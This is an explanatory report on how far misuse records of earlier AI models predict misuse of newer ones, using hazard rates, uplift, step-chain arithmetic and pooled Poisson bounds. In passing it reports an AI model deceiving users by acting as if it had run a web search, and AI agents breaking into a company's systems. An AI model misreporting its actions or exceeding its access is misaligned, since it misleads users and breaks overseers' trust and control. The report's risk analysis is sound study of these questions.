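# How far misuse evidence from earlier AI models applies to newer ones

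## What a misuse track record is and what it is used to show

A misuse track record is what people know about the harmful use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a series of models, while others had access to it. Most such models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and computer code on request, and recent ones also carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Many people have misused them, though no known mass killing has depended on one. The cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic, include espionage, fake dating apps and software for monitoring dissidents.

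Many people treat this record as evidence about future models. They reason that large numbers of people have had access to capable models for years, and some of them must have wanted to do serious harm, yet no catastrophe followed. They conclude that releasing a model commercially carries little risk, and that the next model, as another commercial release, is probably safe too.

Published versions are usually milder. The Korea Times, in *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), argued that hackers with AI help have so far used traditional methods faster or with more sophistication, and that the incidents call for prudence more than panic. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* uses the longer record of earlier technologies, arguing that their risks usually looked more like the old risks than people acknowledged. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* cites newspapers that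 reported on the dangers of radio and scribes who destroyed early printing presses, though its author worries a good deal about hackers and other misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses the record to defend releasing models step by step, because each deployment teaches lessons for the next.

The inference from earlier models' misuse records to newer models gets much of its appeal from the history of GPT-2. OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared malicious uses such as fake news, and much of the industry scoffed, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview on similar grounds. GPT-2's harmless record did not show that this was a second false alarm, because Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, which the much weaker GPT-2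 could not have done.

### The basic terms

A hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm that a record covers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives a rate for modern commercial aviation of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, so the unit of exposure is the flight. The choice of unit is less obvious for AI misuse. Exposure could be counted in years on the market, user-years or attempts at harm, and the results differ enormously. For example, a million students who ask a chatbot about their homework add many user-years but no evidence about what happens when a competent terrorist asks for help.

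Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other tools already available. It depends on skill, since a model that saves an expert a few minutes may let a beginner do something they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible compared with no AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead compares the model with the tools an actor already has. The two baselines differ more over time, because last year's model is now one of those tools. A new model can therefore give a large uplift over a search engine and hardly any over its predecessor.

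In this report, a model generation is a group of models with similar capability, even if they were released at different times. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about six months, so an open model from this autumn belongs to the same generation as the closed models of last spring. The date of a piece of evidence is therefore not enough to tell which generation it concerns. For example, the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved its Fable or Mythos class except for one case of illicit copying.

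Stationarity is the assumption that the hazard rate is the same in the period a record covers and the period being predicted. A woman who has cycled to work for ten years without an accident can expect a similar eleventh year if the route, the traffic and the bicycle stay the same. If she switches to a motorcycle, her record is still some evidence about her eyesight and temper, but much weaker evidence about her chance of a crash. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* uses a more extreme version of this comparison, in which AI might go from bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

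### Three claims in one objection

The objection to the inference is an attack on stationarity. People tend to state it in one breath, but it contains three claims:

1. The hazard rate differs from one model generation to the next.
2. The difference can be abrupt. There may be a capability threshold, a level of model ability above which a specified harm becomes materially more likely.
3. Records from older generations therefore deserve little weight when someone judges a newer one.

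An earlier model's misuse record can be accurate without showing how much a newer model will be misused. That inference also needs an assumption about how the hazard rate changes between generations. If the rate rises modestly with each generation and never jumps, someone who knows roughly how fast it rises can still use the old record for a while. But modest rises add up, so a record from four generations back might deserve little weight even without an abrupt change.

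Suppose misuse risk jumps once models reach some capability threshold. If tests before release can show whether a new model has reached it, the record from models below the threshold is still evidence about every new model that is also below it. Part of any record also depends more on people than on models, including how many people want to commit mass murder and how soon the police notice them. That part carries over fairly well whatever the next model can do.

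A new model may also be safer than the one it replaces. In that case, years without misuse incidents from the old model are stronger evidence of safety for the new model than for the old one.

### What changes between generations

The model's ability, its safeguards, its users and their skill, and the outside world's defences all change from one model to the next. A change in any of them could invalidate an inference from an earlier model's misuse record to a newer model.

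Most writers have a change in ability in mind. CSIS describes it with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, training, materials and staff. A model adds rungs to the ladder, and one more rung may bring a trained virologist to the gate but leave a novice far below it. A track record includes only the people who got through the gate, so it contains almost no information about how far short everyone else fell.

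A model's abilities can also grow after release. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of a system, says GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also says it is difficult to rule out that an AI system could become dangerous through later scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. The paper therefore calls for a large margin of safety whenever a developer argues that a model is too weak to do harm.

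Safeguards are the refusal training, automatic filters (classifiers), access rules and account bans that limit harmful use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) separates the argument that a system lacks a dangerous capability from the argument that safeguards keep people from misusing a capability it has. An earlier model may have a record of little misuse for either reason. If the model was too weak to help people cause harm, nobody seriously tested its safeguards, and the record is no evidence that similar safeguards will hold around a stronger model. If the safeguards prevented misuse, the record applies to the next model only while the developer maintains them.

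Safeguards may well improve in newer models, but they may also lapse. The Korea Times cites independent evaluations in which newer models often beat their predecessors on safety benchmarks even as they became more capable. However, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the classifiers that block bioweapon-related output make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's models, and he fears that competing firms will be tempted to drop theirs.

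The users change as well. Amodei argues that catastrophic violence has been rare partly because people with the ability to commit it seldom have the motive, and that a capable model could give the ability to people who do have the motive. Attackers also learn, even when the model stays the same. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used a method for running largely autonomous attacks; by September 2026, it had found the method among every class of attacker it investigated. A developer can also narrow the set of users by restricting access, and OpenAI lists limiting a model to trusted users among its options. A first year with little misuse would then be evidence about the trusted users and a poor guide to what would happen after a general release.

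Outside defences can get stronger or weaker while a model stays the same. The abilities that help an intruder also help the people repairing the damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, CSIS reports. Defences in biology look weaker. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. If governments made screening of such orders compulsory, the hazard would fall for every model, old and new. It could also rise for every model if the steps in a harmful plan that do not involve AI get easier, a possibility that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes.

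### Many small harms, no large ones

How much a misuse record can show depends heavily on the type of harm. Fraud and phishing happen constantly, so an investigator can count cases under one model and compare that with the count under the next. A table in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists many incidents of criminal misuse, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. For catastrophic risk, it lists limited real-world exposure and evidence that comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

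When events are frequent, assuming that their rate will stay the same can predict fairly well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They studied misbehaviour by the model itself, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving a user about its tools, so their results bear on misuse only by analogy. For the release of GPT-5.4, they compared two forecasts across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One assumed that each kind would stay as common as it had been in the preceding model. The other came from replaying old conversations with the new model before release. The replay forecast did better on 11 of the 20 kinds and no better on average.

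Even there, the replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between the two models. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no earlier record could have contained it. Williams and colleagues add two cautions that matter more for misuse than for the faults they measured. Their results give no assurance about sudden, large changes in a model's tools and capabilities, and a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

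In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contrasts the huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks with the fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few, she says, it is hard to tell whether people are stopped by a lack of knowledge or by something else. None of the known attacks involved AI. If the chatbots of 2023 had made it easy for a beginner to make a plague, somebody might have tried by now, so the lack of AI-assisted attacks is some evidence against the more extreme claims about those models. It is much weaker evidence about how much a stronger model would help the same beginner, which is usually the question people cite it to answer.

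Amodei would bet against a biological attack at the moment one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk added up over millions of people and a few years. If he is right, a model could cross a dangerous threshold and still have the same clean record as a harmless model for some time. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of such models will become clear only after a major misuse. By October 2025, developers had added safeguards to their most capable models without waiting for such an event, although the evidence that AI could help make biological weapons was still limited and contested, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

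## Why misuse uplift might rise sharply, and why it might not

In theory, uplift from AI models could rise abruptly without an abrupt rise in what they can do. A serious attack is usually a long project, and small gains on every part of it can greatly raise the chance that somebody finishes it and bring it within reach of many more people. The simple calculations below illustrate the size of both effects, using invented probabilities that don't represent any particular kind of attack.

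### A chain of steps

Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and getting one right doesn't change the odds on any other. An attacker who gets each step right with probability p will finish with probability p^10. With a 50% chance at each step, the attacker finishes about 0.1% of the time. If a model raises that chance to 80%, the attacker finishes about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60% of the time.

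Raising a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 80% might look like ordinary progress on a test, but it makes a ten-step project about 110 times likelier to succeed. Going from 80% to 95% multiplies success by less than six, though it adds far more successes in absolute terms. The multiple matters more for judging an old track record because, if the number of attempts stays the same, it equals the risk ratio, which is the new model's hazard rate divided by the old one's.

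If twenty groups each try a project once, and the project has ten steps that must all succeed, a 50% chance of success at each step gives an expected 0.02 successes, so almost certainly no group will succeed. At 60% a step, all twenty groups would still fail about 89% of the time. At 80%, about two would be expected to succeed. A record of no successes is therefore not enough to tell whether the old model was one generation or several away from helping some groups succeed.

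Of the formula's strong assumptions, independence is the most doubtful, because some attackers are better than others at nearly everything. Suppose half of the attackers get each step right 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The average is still 50% a step, but 30% of attackers finish instead of 0.1%. In the limiting case, where anyone who manages one step manages them all, the chance of finishing is p, so it goes from 50% to 80% to 95% with no sharp rise. Variation among attackers makes the curve flatter. It also means the first successes should come early, from the most skilled people, so a long record without successes under weak models is some evidence that few such people are trying, or that something other than skill is stopping them.

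Real attackers can also retry failed steps. With up to three tries at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.08% if each try has a 20% chance of success, and 26% if each try has a 50% chance. Retries therefore move the steep part of the curve to weaker models but don't remove it. A retry only helps an attacker who can tell that the step failed, and it takes time and money and adds to the risk of getting caught. A model that is good at spotting mistakes might therefore add more uplift than its success rate on single steps suggests.

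The last assumption is that the attacker depends on the model for everything. An expert might already have a 95% chance of getting each of seven of the ten steps right and need help only with the other three. If the model's chance of success on each of those three rises from 50% to 80%, the expert's chance of finishing rises from 9% to 36%. That is a fourfold rise, compared with the 110-fold rise for a novice.

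| Chance per step (or per try) | One try at each of ten steps | Up to three tries at each step | Expert who needs help with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% | 9% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% | 60% |

Researchers have seen something like the novice's curve in a harmless setting. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 language models on puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and above that level scores rose sharply. The researchers then fitted a trend to the accuracy of all but the top five models at each step. The trend predicted the stronger models well at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one. In one set of puzzles the last step was a simple division, which takes little skill, so the researchers suggest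 that the jump came from errors accumulating along the way. A model working through a puzzle alone is closer to the bare formula than a real attacker is, because an attacker can retry steps and ask friends for help.

### The pool of capable attackers

One can also hold the project fixed and count the people who could carry it out. Suppose the relevant skill is normally distributed and the project needs someone four standard deviations above the average, which about 32 people in a million are. If a model lowers the requirement to three standard deviations, 1,350 in a million qualify, and if the next model lowers it to two, 22,750 do. Each model lowers the requirement by the same amount, but the pool grows 43-fold and then 17-fold because so few people are at the far end of the distribution.

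Most people able to carry out an attack would never do so. If one person in a million wants to, or 8,000 people worldwide, and these people are as skilled as everyone else, the expected number who are both willing and able rises from 0.25 to 11 to 182 over the three model generations. If they are less skilled than average, which is close to what Amodei argues, the rise comes later and is steeper. If their average skill is one standard deviation lower, the three figures become 0.002, 0.25 and 11. The record from the first two generations would then probably be clean and would tell us very little about the third.

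But nobody knows whether the relevant skill follows a bell curve, and the factor of 43 depends on the extreme end, where there is the least data. If the number of people instead fell tenfold with each further standard deviation, each model would enlarge the pool tenfold. The effect is also weaker for organised groups, since a group that can recruit a specialist has less need for a model that imitates one. Multiplying the pool's growth of 43 by the chain's growth of 110 would count the same help twice, because a model usually lowers the required skill by making the steps easier.

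People seldom attempt what they expect to fail at, so an AI model that improves the odds of success may also increase the number of attempts. The simple versions of both models leave out this effect.

CSIS relies partly on this kind of reasoning when it defines a "significantly dangerous" capability as one that expands the set of people who can achieve the harm, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of an attack. Attackers have made similar gains without AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the internet once let 15-year-olds bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They write that this completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief period. Better software and faster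 patching later reduced the problem.

### Steps a model cannot help with

Both models so far assume that AI can help with every obstacle an attacker faces. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that attackers often have to combine AI with other capabilities. For example, an attacker who has designed a new toxin must still get the ingredients, make it and distribute it, and a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic. The number of people who want to cause the harm is another such limit, and hands-on skill may be one too.

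Now suppose the chain had an eleventh step that no model could help with and that succeeded 1% of the time. The chance of finishing would be 0.001% if each of the other ten steps succeeded 50% of the time, 0.11% at 80% and 0.60% at 95%. Even a perfect model could not raise the chance above 1%, whereas without the eleventh step every attempt with that model would succeed.

The cap makes the risk from every generation of models a hundred times lower, but it doesn't change the ratio between generations. Raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 80% still multiplies the risk by 110. A materials bottleneck is therefore a good reason to think that the absolute risk is low, but it justifies applying the old record to newer models only if the old models already brought attackers close to the cap. If the old models gave attackers a 95% success rate at each step, further improvement could multiply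 the risk by at most 1.7, and their record would apply to later models quite well.

It therefore matters how we know that the cap exists. The lack of successful attacks using chatbots that were bad at all ten of the other steps is no evidence for it, because those attackers would have failed even without a cap. The history of skilled attackers who had the knowledge and still failed is much better evidence, and it is as relevant to a strong model as to a weak one.

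A 1% success rate on a step could also mean that every attacker has a 1% chance of completing it, or that 1% of attackers already have what it requires, such as a laboratory, and the rest never will. In the second case, a better model does nothing for most attackers but raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 60% for the few with a laboratory. CSIS takes a similar view of biology. It says it is hard to argue that a malicious novice will soon be able to make biological weapons, but that AI may strengthen a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider.

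The cap is lower in some domains than in others. CSIS notes that whole cyber operations take place online, where a model can do most of the work, while AI can explain uranium enrichment but not supply centrifuges or fissile material. A cap can also rise. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi mentions "o-ring" arguments that AI isn't very useful so long as a human must stay in the loop, which would make removing the last need for the human "a really big deal". In the example, raising the chance of success at the eleventh step from 1% to 50% would raise the total from 0.6% to 30%, with the other ten steps still at 95% each.

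### OpenAI's case for continuous progress

In March 2025 OpenAI set out a view of AI progress that makes misuse records from earlier models much more useful. It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single moment when systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, releasing models step by step, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, shows the company how people misuse them, which helps it make the next one safe. It also gives society time to adapt.

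The chain model gives this position some support. Suppose that each release raises the chance of completing each step by five percentage points, starting from 50%. The first release then multiplies the chance of finishing the whole chain by 2.6, and the sixth, which takes the chance per step to 80%, multiplies it by 1.9. Someone who had watched each release closely would never have been far wrong about the next one. But over all six releases the chance of finishing grows 110-fold, so the continuous view gives good reason to rely on the latest model's record and hardly any to rely on one from several releases ago. OpenAI claims no more than this, calling insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

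The position is weakest on harms too rare to observe. Twenty attempts per release would be unlikely to produce a success until the chance of success at each step reached about 70%, so for the first several releases the developer would probably have no successes to learn from, however carefully it watched. It would have to learn from failed attempts, if it could detect them. The argument for learning through release is strong for frequent harms such as fraud, which don't have this problem.

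OpenAI says that the usefulness of its systems has grown steadily, but success on long projects can rise steeply even when usefulness grows steadily. Also, if a developer improves a model smoothly for a year before releasing it, the public gets a year's progress in one day.

Thezvi accepts iterative deployment for now, "subject to proper precautions and mitigations", but disputes its assumption that progress is continuous. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible cases where OpenAI's own progress felt discontinuous. He thinks that people who rely on past performance for assurance while AI improves exponentially will inevitably respond too late. He also disagrees with OpenAI about GPT-2, arguing that nobody knew in advance what the model would do in malicious hands and that the staged release tested this while OpenAI could still switch it off. He concludes that iterative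 deployment works well only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a related complaint. He argued that the statement subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, this standard is poorly suited to rare harms, because a short record almost never contains such evidence.

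OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a newer model had exposed failures its tests had missed, and that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The failures were the model's own misbehaviour, not misuse by outsiders. The episode can be read as supporting either side, because the old tests and experience had not been enough to predict how the new model would behave, but cautious early use did catch the problem.

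### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a broader case against sudden harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to become products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to noticeably raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Similarly, a study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but argue that the economic effects would still be gradual.

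In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the slow diffusion of AI supports their claims about jobs, while their claims about misuse depend on the balance between attackers and defenders. They note that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Companies' slowness to use AI is therefore not evidence that criminals will also be slow to use new models.

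They describe a phishing attack as a series of tasks: scanning social media profiles, choosing targets, writing personal messages and exploiting the accounts of those who fall for them. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They therefore consider training a model to refuse a weaker defence than downstream measures such as email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they want defenders to concentrate on the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

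If they are right, a record of little harm is mostly evidence about those defences, and it stays relevant for any new model whose users face the same ones. That is a stronger reason to trust old records than the continuity of AI progress, because it would still hold after a sudden jump in ability. Long chains of steps also help the defender. If a better model raises the success rate of every step from 80% to 95%, defenders can cancel the gain by making each step about a sixth less likely to succeed, or a single step nearly six times harder.

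Existing defences developed over decades against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defenders can and should strengthen them, but defenders still have to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also say that governments have invested too little. CSIS reports that the US government's updated framework for screening orders of genetic material, due in August 2025, remains unfinished. A lack of recorded harm under existing defences doesn't show that they can withstand a much larger or more skilled set of attackers.

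*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what its surroundings allow it to do (power), and argue that people can prevent AI systems from acquiring power by supervising them. Supervision works better against accidents and runaway systems than against misuse, because a malicious user decides how much freedom to give the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI systems improving themselves, which might cause some discontinuities in impact, and they recommend early warning systems for it.

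*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that "speed limits" constrain its progress. For misuse, the disagreement about spread matters less than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their claim of slow spread to attackers. The main question is whether defenders can improve the steps outside the model as fast as AI improves the steps inside it.

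Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. If they are right, nobody can turn the clean record of earlier models into a small probability of catastrophe for the next one either.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether models' abilities themselves appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes in a survey of the idea across the sciences. In the typical case, models do no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain size, and then do far better. Examples included multi-step reasoning and specialised coding.

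Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage produced by how researchers score models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument. Measures such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly right answer, show sharp jumps, but the probability that a model assigns to each correct piece of the answer improves smoothly and predictably over the same range of model sizes. If an answer has ten parts, each correct with probability p, and all of them must be correct, the score is p^10, as in the chain of steps.

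Later work has supported parts of both positions. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks still jumps under a smooth measure, and that the jump comes when the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during training, falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to redefine emergence by loss instead of size. That definition would help in judging which older evidence applies to a new model, since two models of different sizes can have the same loss, and a small new model may be comparable to large older ones.

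The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang reanalysed the results of 1,186 open models on six standard benchmarks and of 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. Sun and Wang argue that most of the evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of famous models. Their benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, so the result applies to misuse only by analogy, but it is a good reason not to assume that sudden jumps are the usual pattern.

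*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of a training run. With some seeds performance improved steadily with scale, and with others it jumped. On some tasks the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and larger models were more likely to have learned it. So the chance of having a skill may rise smoothly with scale, while any particular model either has it or doesn't. If the same is true of dangerous skills, one model's misuse record might not apply even to another model of the same size trained on the same data. This inference is tentative, because the experiments used toy models and partly retrained language models, since training many large models from scratch costs too much.

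### Abrupt outcomes from smooth scores

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that every ability improves steadily and only seems to jump under measures like exact match, misuse uplift could still rise sharply. They advise researchers to use a measure that gives partial credit, since it shows the steady progress that exact match hides. But an attack with nine good steps and one bad one fails, so success in an attack is something like an exact-match score.

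The mirage argument does show that testers can predict a sharp rise if they know the chance of success at each step of an attack and how the steps fit together. Measurements of the new model are therefore much more useful than the old model's misuse record, which contains only finished attacks and the failures that somebody noticed.

However, such forecasts can easily be wrong. If testers estimate an 80% chance of success at each step and could be off by five points either way, the chance of finishing ten steps is anywhere between 6% and 20%. Better tools can also change the estimate by suddenly raising what an existing model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test of finding software flaws in which new scaffolding raised the same model's score from 5% to 71% on a first attempt.

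Barnett and Thiergart also criticise the hope that warning signs will come first. Developers' safety frameworks often rely on precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to react. But the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or a common cause, such as a better way of using the model, may produce both at once. In either case, a developer could have no warning even if the last model had clean test results and a clean misuse record.

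Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about AI systems that act on their own. Outsiders cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, so sufficiently thorough tests of the finished model could find a sudden dangerous ability in time for the developer to add safeguards or withhold the release. This works only if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities and the developer can keep the model from being stolen. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing tests did not meet that standard.

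## The statistics of pooling records from different models

A clean misuse record lets us calculate an upper limit on a model's plausible hazard rate. To calculate a newer model's limit from an older model's record, we also need a value for the risk ratio r, the new model's hazard rate divided by the old one's. We can restate much of the dispute about old records as a dispute about r.

### An upper bound from clean records

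The Poisson model, the usual starting point for rare events, assumes that serious misuse events happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then exp(−λt). At a rate of 12 a year, the chance of seeing none in three months is about 5%, so three months without an event give a 95% upper bound of 12 events a year. For an event-free record of t years, the bound is about 3/t events a year, because exp(−3) is about 0.05.

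If older models also have T clean years, at a rate of λ/r, the chance of that clean record was exp(−λT/r). The chance that both records are clean is the product, exp(−λ(t + T/r)), and the 95% upper bound on the new model's rate becomes about 3/(t + T/r). The old record therefore counts as T/r years of experience with the new model, which is called its effective exposure.

The table below assumes four clean years on older models and three clean months on a new one. The numbers are illustrative, and the value of 110 comes from the earlier example of a ten-step project.

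| Risk ratio r | What the four old years are worth | 95% upper bound on the new model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new model safer) | 8 years | 0.36 events a year |
| 1 (full pooling) | 4 years | 0.71 |
| 5 | 10 months | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5 months | 4.6 |
| 110 | 13 days | 10.5 |
| No pooling | nothing | 12 |

The old record changes the bound a lot if r is small and hardly at all if r is large. But even full pooling leaves a bound of about seven events a decade, which is not reassuring if the event is a mass-casualty attack. Lowering the bound to one a century would take 300 years without an event. A few years without a catastrophe rule out the claim that the old models were causing several a year, but they can't establish that the rate is acceptably low, even for the old models.

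### Why r has to come from outside the records

Two clean records contain no information about r, the ratio between the new model's rate and the old models' rate. If the rate has been 0.2 events a year on every model, the chance of four clean years followed by three clean months is 43%. The chance is also 43% if the old models' rate was 0.13 and the new model's rate is 1.3. You can't tell from the records alone whether the rate stayed constant or rose tenfold.

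The records provide evidence about r only once an event happens. Suppose the first event came in the new model's first three months. If the rate had stayed the same for all 51 months, the chance of a single event falling in the last three would be 1 in 17, so this would be fairly good evidence that the rate had risen. However, it would come too late to help prevent that event.

Frequent harms such as fraud don't have this problem, because investigators can estimate r from case counts, adjusted for the number of users. But r for fraud may be a poor estimate of r for an elaborate attack. If the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 80%, a one-step crime becomes 1.6 times as likely to succeed and a ten-step project 110 times as likely.

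*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on the results of earlier human studies and using it to predict a new AI model's harmful uplift from its benchmark scores, which are easier to get. Large human studies of uplift can take months, and developers release new models much faster than that. Researchers would still run human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift passed a preset level. The paper also recommends different predictors for different dangers, since the skills that predict biological risk may not predict cyberattacks. The ratio of two such predictions would be an estimate of r if the number of attempts stayed the same. But if every model in the earlier studies was below a capability threshold, there would be no data on what happens above it. Forecasters' estimates of risk at different levels of capability also imply values of r.

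Even a small chance of a high r can raise the upper bound on the new model's rate considerably. Suppose someone who has seen both clean records thinks there is a 90% chance that r is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 10, and starts with no view about the new model's rate. Their 95% upper bound is about 1.2 events a year, compared with 0.71 if they were sure that r is 1. Anyone who wants the full benefit of the old record therefore needs good evidence against a large rise, not just a belief that one is unlikely.

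### How quickly an old record expires

Developers release models in a series, so r is different for each old model. Suppose the hazard rate doubles every D months. A clean month from s months ago then counts as 2^(−s/D) of a clean month today. Even an unlimited clean record counts as at most D/ln 2, or about 1.44D, months of present exposure. That limit is 5.8 months if the rate doubles every four months and 17 months if it doubles every 12.

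However long the record gets, the upper bound therefore can't fall below 6.2 events a year if the hazard doubles every four months, or 2.1 a year if it doubles every 12 months. Half of an endless record's value comes from the last D months. With a 12-month doubling time, four clean years are worth 16 of the possible 17 months, so a developer with four years of experience has nearly as much evidence as one with forty.

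These figures are also illustrations, because nobody has measured D for serious misuse. D may differ from the doubling times that testers measure for AI capabilities, since risk can rise faster or slower than capability. The hazard rate could also fall over time, for instance if outside defences improved, and old clean months would then count for more than recent ones.

If the old models could not help with a particular attack at all, r is effectively infinite for that attack, and only the time since a model crossed the capability threshold counts. A model that crossed it three months ago, with no events since, has an upper bound of 12 events a year, even if its predecessors had no events in a century. The crossing may come after the release date, because new scaffolding can push an existing model over the threshold.

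Attacks also take time to prepare. If a kind of attack takes six months to prepare, three months without one on the new model are no evidence about attacks begun after its release. The first months above a threshold are therefore the least informative part of the record, and they are also when people are most likely to cite the absence of attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the broader problem an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities change quickly, evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed.

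### Years, users or attempts

All of these calculations measure exposure in calendar years, but the number of people using AI models has grown. If the number of attackers has grown with it, a recent year contains more opportunity for misuse than an early one.

Suppose the number of users doubled every year and each user was equally likely to cause a serious event. If the first year contains one unit of user-years, the four old years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units. The new model's first three months add 4 more, because the current rate is 16 units a year. With no serious events in these 19 units, the upper bound is about 0.16 events per unit, or 2.5 events a year at the present number of users, compared with 0.71 when counting calendar years. The growth in users has the same effect as a hazard rate that doubles every year.

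If the risk per user and the number of users both double every year, the hazard quadruples every year, and even an infinitely long record without incidents provides only as much evidence as about 8.7 months without incidents at the current hazard rate.

Counting the old record as billions of conversations without a catastrophe, rather than four years without one, doesn't strengthen the evidence. The larger number gives a tiny bound on the risk per conversation, but one then has to multiply that bound by the billions of conversations people will have with the new model.

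The best unit of exposure would be serious attempts, but nobody has a reliable count of them because people who give up early seldom leave a trace. If the number of people who want to commit mass murder has barely changed while the number of students and office workers using chatbots has risen sharply, calendar years approximate attempts better than user-years do.

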